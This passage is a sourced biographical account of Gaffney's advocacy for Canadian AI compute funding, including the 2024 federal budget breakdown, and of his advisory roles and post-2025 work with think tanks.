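Gaffney made his most detailed case for AI compute, the specialised computing power needed to train and run AI models. He told the Empire Club that it had not been a key part of the original national strategy. He said generative AI had then raised the computing power required by "thousands of times" in a year, but gave no source. Other governments, he said, were already buying capacity and using their purchasing power to secure supplies. He wanted Canada to do the same and to build suitable data centres that ran on green power.

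He said the issue was urgent because recruits' questions had changed. Students and faculty used to want to know who they would work with, but now they first asked what compute and data they would get. If Canada had no good answer, new researchers would stay away, and those already in the country might leave, along with the start-ups around them. He called this "a national supply chain risk". By data he meant "sovereign data", such as Canadian climate, health and city records.

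This was a forecast. At the same event, Gaffney said that more than 90 percent of graduates of Ontario's AI master's programmes found work in Canada, and that a similar share were still there several years later. He also had an interest in the outcome, because Vector's researchers would benefit from public compute. Neither point shows that he was wrong, and federal officials came to share his view of the shortage.

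The 2024 federal budget included a $2.4 billion package for AI. The Vector Institute wrote that it and its partners had contributed to this by making the case to policymakers, the media and the public. According to Gaffney's profile at Statecraft, he played "a key role" in the economic and business case for $2.4 billion of AI compute, and for more than $300 million for "sovereign health data" in the 2026 AI strategy.

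The first sum is right for the whole package but too high for compute. Mark Schaan, a senior official at the federal industry department, described the funding to a Senate committee in February 2026, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026):

| Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|
| Public supercomputers | 1,000 |
| Growing private AI companies, under the compute strategy | 700 |
| Compute costs of small and medium-sized companies | 300 |
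| Regional programme for selling and adopting AI | 200 |
| Help for smaller companies with generative AI and deep learning | 100 |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | 50 |

Only the first three items, worth $2 billion, belong to the compute strategy. Schaan did not say that the other three came from the same package, but all six add up to $2.35 billion, very close to the package's total. The safety institute received one-fortieth as much as compute.

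Independent records from BetaKit and the Empire Club show Gaffney campaigning for compute about two months before the budget. He also told the Empire Club that Vector was working closely with the government on it. There is no known outside account of how much difference he made. Many others wanted the same thing, including Jacobs, who sat beside him on the panel. When Schaan summarised the strategy for the senators, he credited no outside advocate. The claim that Gaffney played "a key role" may be fair, but his profile is the only source for it.

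Two years later, Schaan told the committee that Canada still lagged behind many of its G7 partners in high-performance computing. The government had not invited proposals for large AI data centres until that January.

The claim about health data is harder to assess. The 2026 strategy is called AI for All (Torys' *Building trust in AI*). The federal government launched it in June 2026 with a target of raising business adoption from 12 to 60 percent by 2034, and pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to start-ups and to companies deploying AI, Hemmadi reported. But Gaffney's profile is the only known source for both the $300 million figure and its use for health data. He had called for better access to health data in 2024, so he was at least an early supporter of the idea. By 2026, though, he had been out of the chief executive's job for more than a year, and the government had consulted 11,300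 people and a task force of 28 on the strategy.

### Advisory roles

Gaffney held three advisory posts while he ran Vector. None gave him the power to make policy, and there is no public record of his contributions to them.

The first was on the Government of Canada Advisory Council on AI, a group of outside experts who advise on AI policy. His Vector Institute profile still lists him as a member, but it predates this year's changes. In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed a new 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which will advise on competitiveness, AI adoption, infrastructure, research and the use of AI in the public service. Its members include Jacobs and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. None of Gaffney's profiles mentions a seat on it, and it is unclear whether the older council still meets.

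He also belonged to the OECD's expert group on compute and climate, which studies the computing power countries need for AI and its environmental effects. The group's work fits his call for data centres with green power. His OECD.AI page still describes him as Vector's chief executive, so it is not reliable evidence that he remains in the group.

In September 2023 Gaffney joined the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which brings together companies, governments and civil society to recommend how to design, develop and deploy generative AI responsibly. The Vector Institute (2023) announced that he would bring its AI Trust and Safety Principles to the alliance. Jeff Clune, a Vector faculty member, joined a separate group on technical safeguards, whose subjects included alignment with human values and areas that should be off limits to AI developers.

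### Work since March 2025

Vector's profile of Gaffney still lists him as Special Advisor to the Chair, but his other recent profiles leave out the title. It isn't clear whether he still holds the post, and there is no public list of what he has done in it.

His main business title is now founder and chief executive of Lambay Group, whose clients and projects remain unknown.

The Centre for Strategic Statecraft lists Gaffney in *Our People* as one of 19 advisory board members, along with former diplomats, academics and public officials. The centre is a non-partisan Canadian think tank and registered charity. It launched in Vancouver on 8 September 2026 to connect foreign policy with economic security, technology, energy and defence (Centre for Strategic Statecraft, 2026). One of its four main programmes is on AI and quantum technology, and aims to work with trusted countries to turn Canadian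 research into industry and investment. The centre has not said which programmes Gaffney advises, though the AI programme is the obvious fit.

His connection with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, which studies Canada's relations with Asia, is less clear. The foundation profiles him as a corporate director and adviser on AI and "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a term for computing and data services under a country's own control, but lists no position for him there. He may have spoken at an event or advised on a project.

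The two organisations are linked through Vina Nadjibulla, the think tank's co-founder and chief executive, who was the foundation's vice-president for research and strategy until July 2026. Gaffney's profiles at the two organisations also share whole sentences. In July 2025 the foundation helped to organise a meeting in Seoul where Canadian and South Korean officials, executives and academics discussed AI. One idea was to use Korean chips in Canadian data centres, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Summary Report*. This is close to the work Gaffney now advertises, but there is no evidence that he took part in the meeting.
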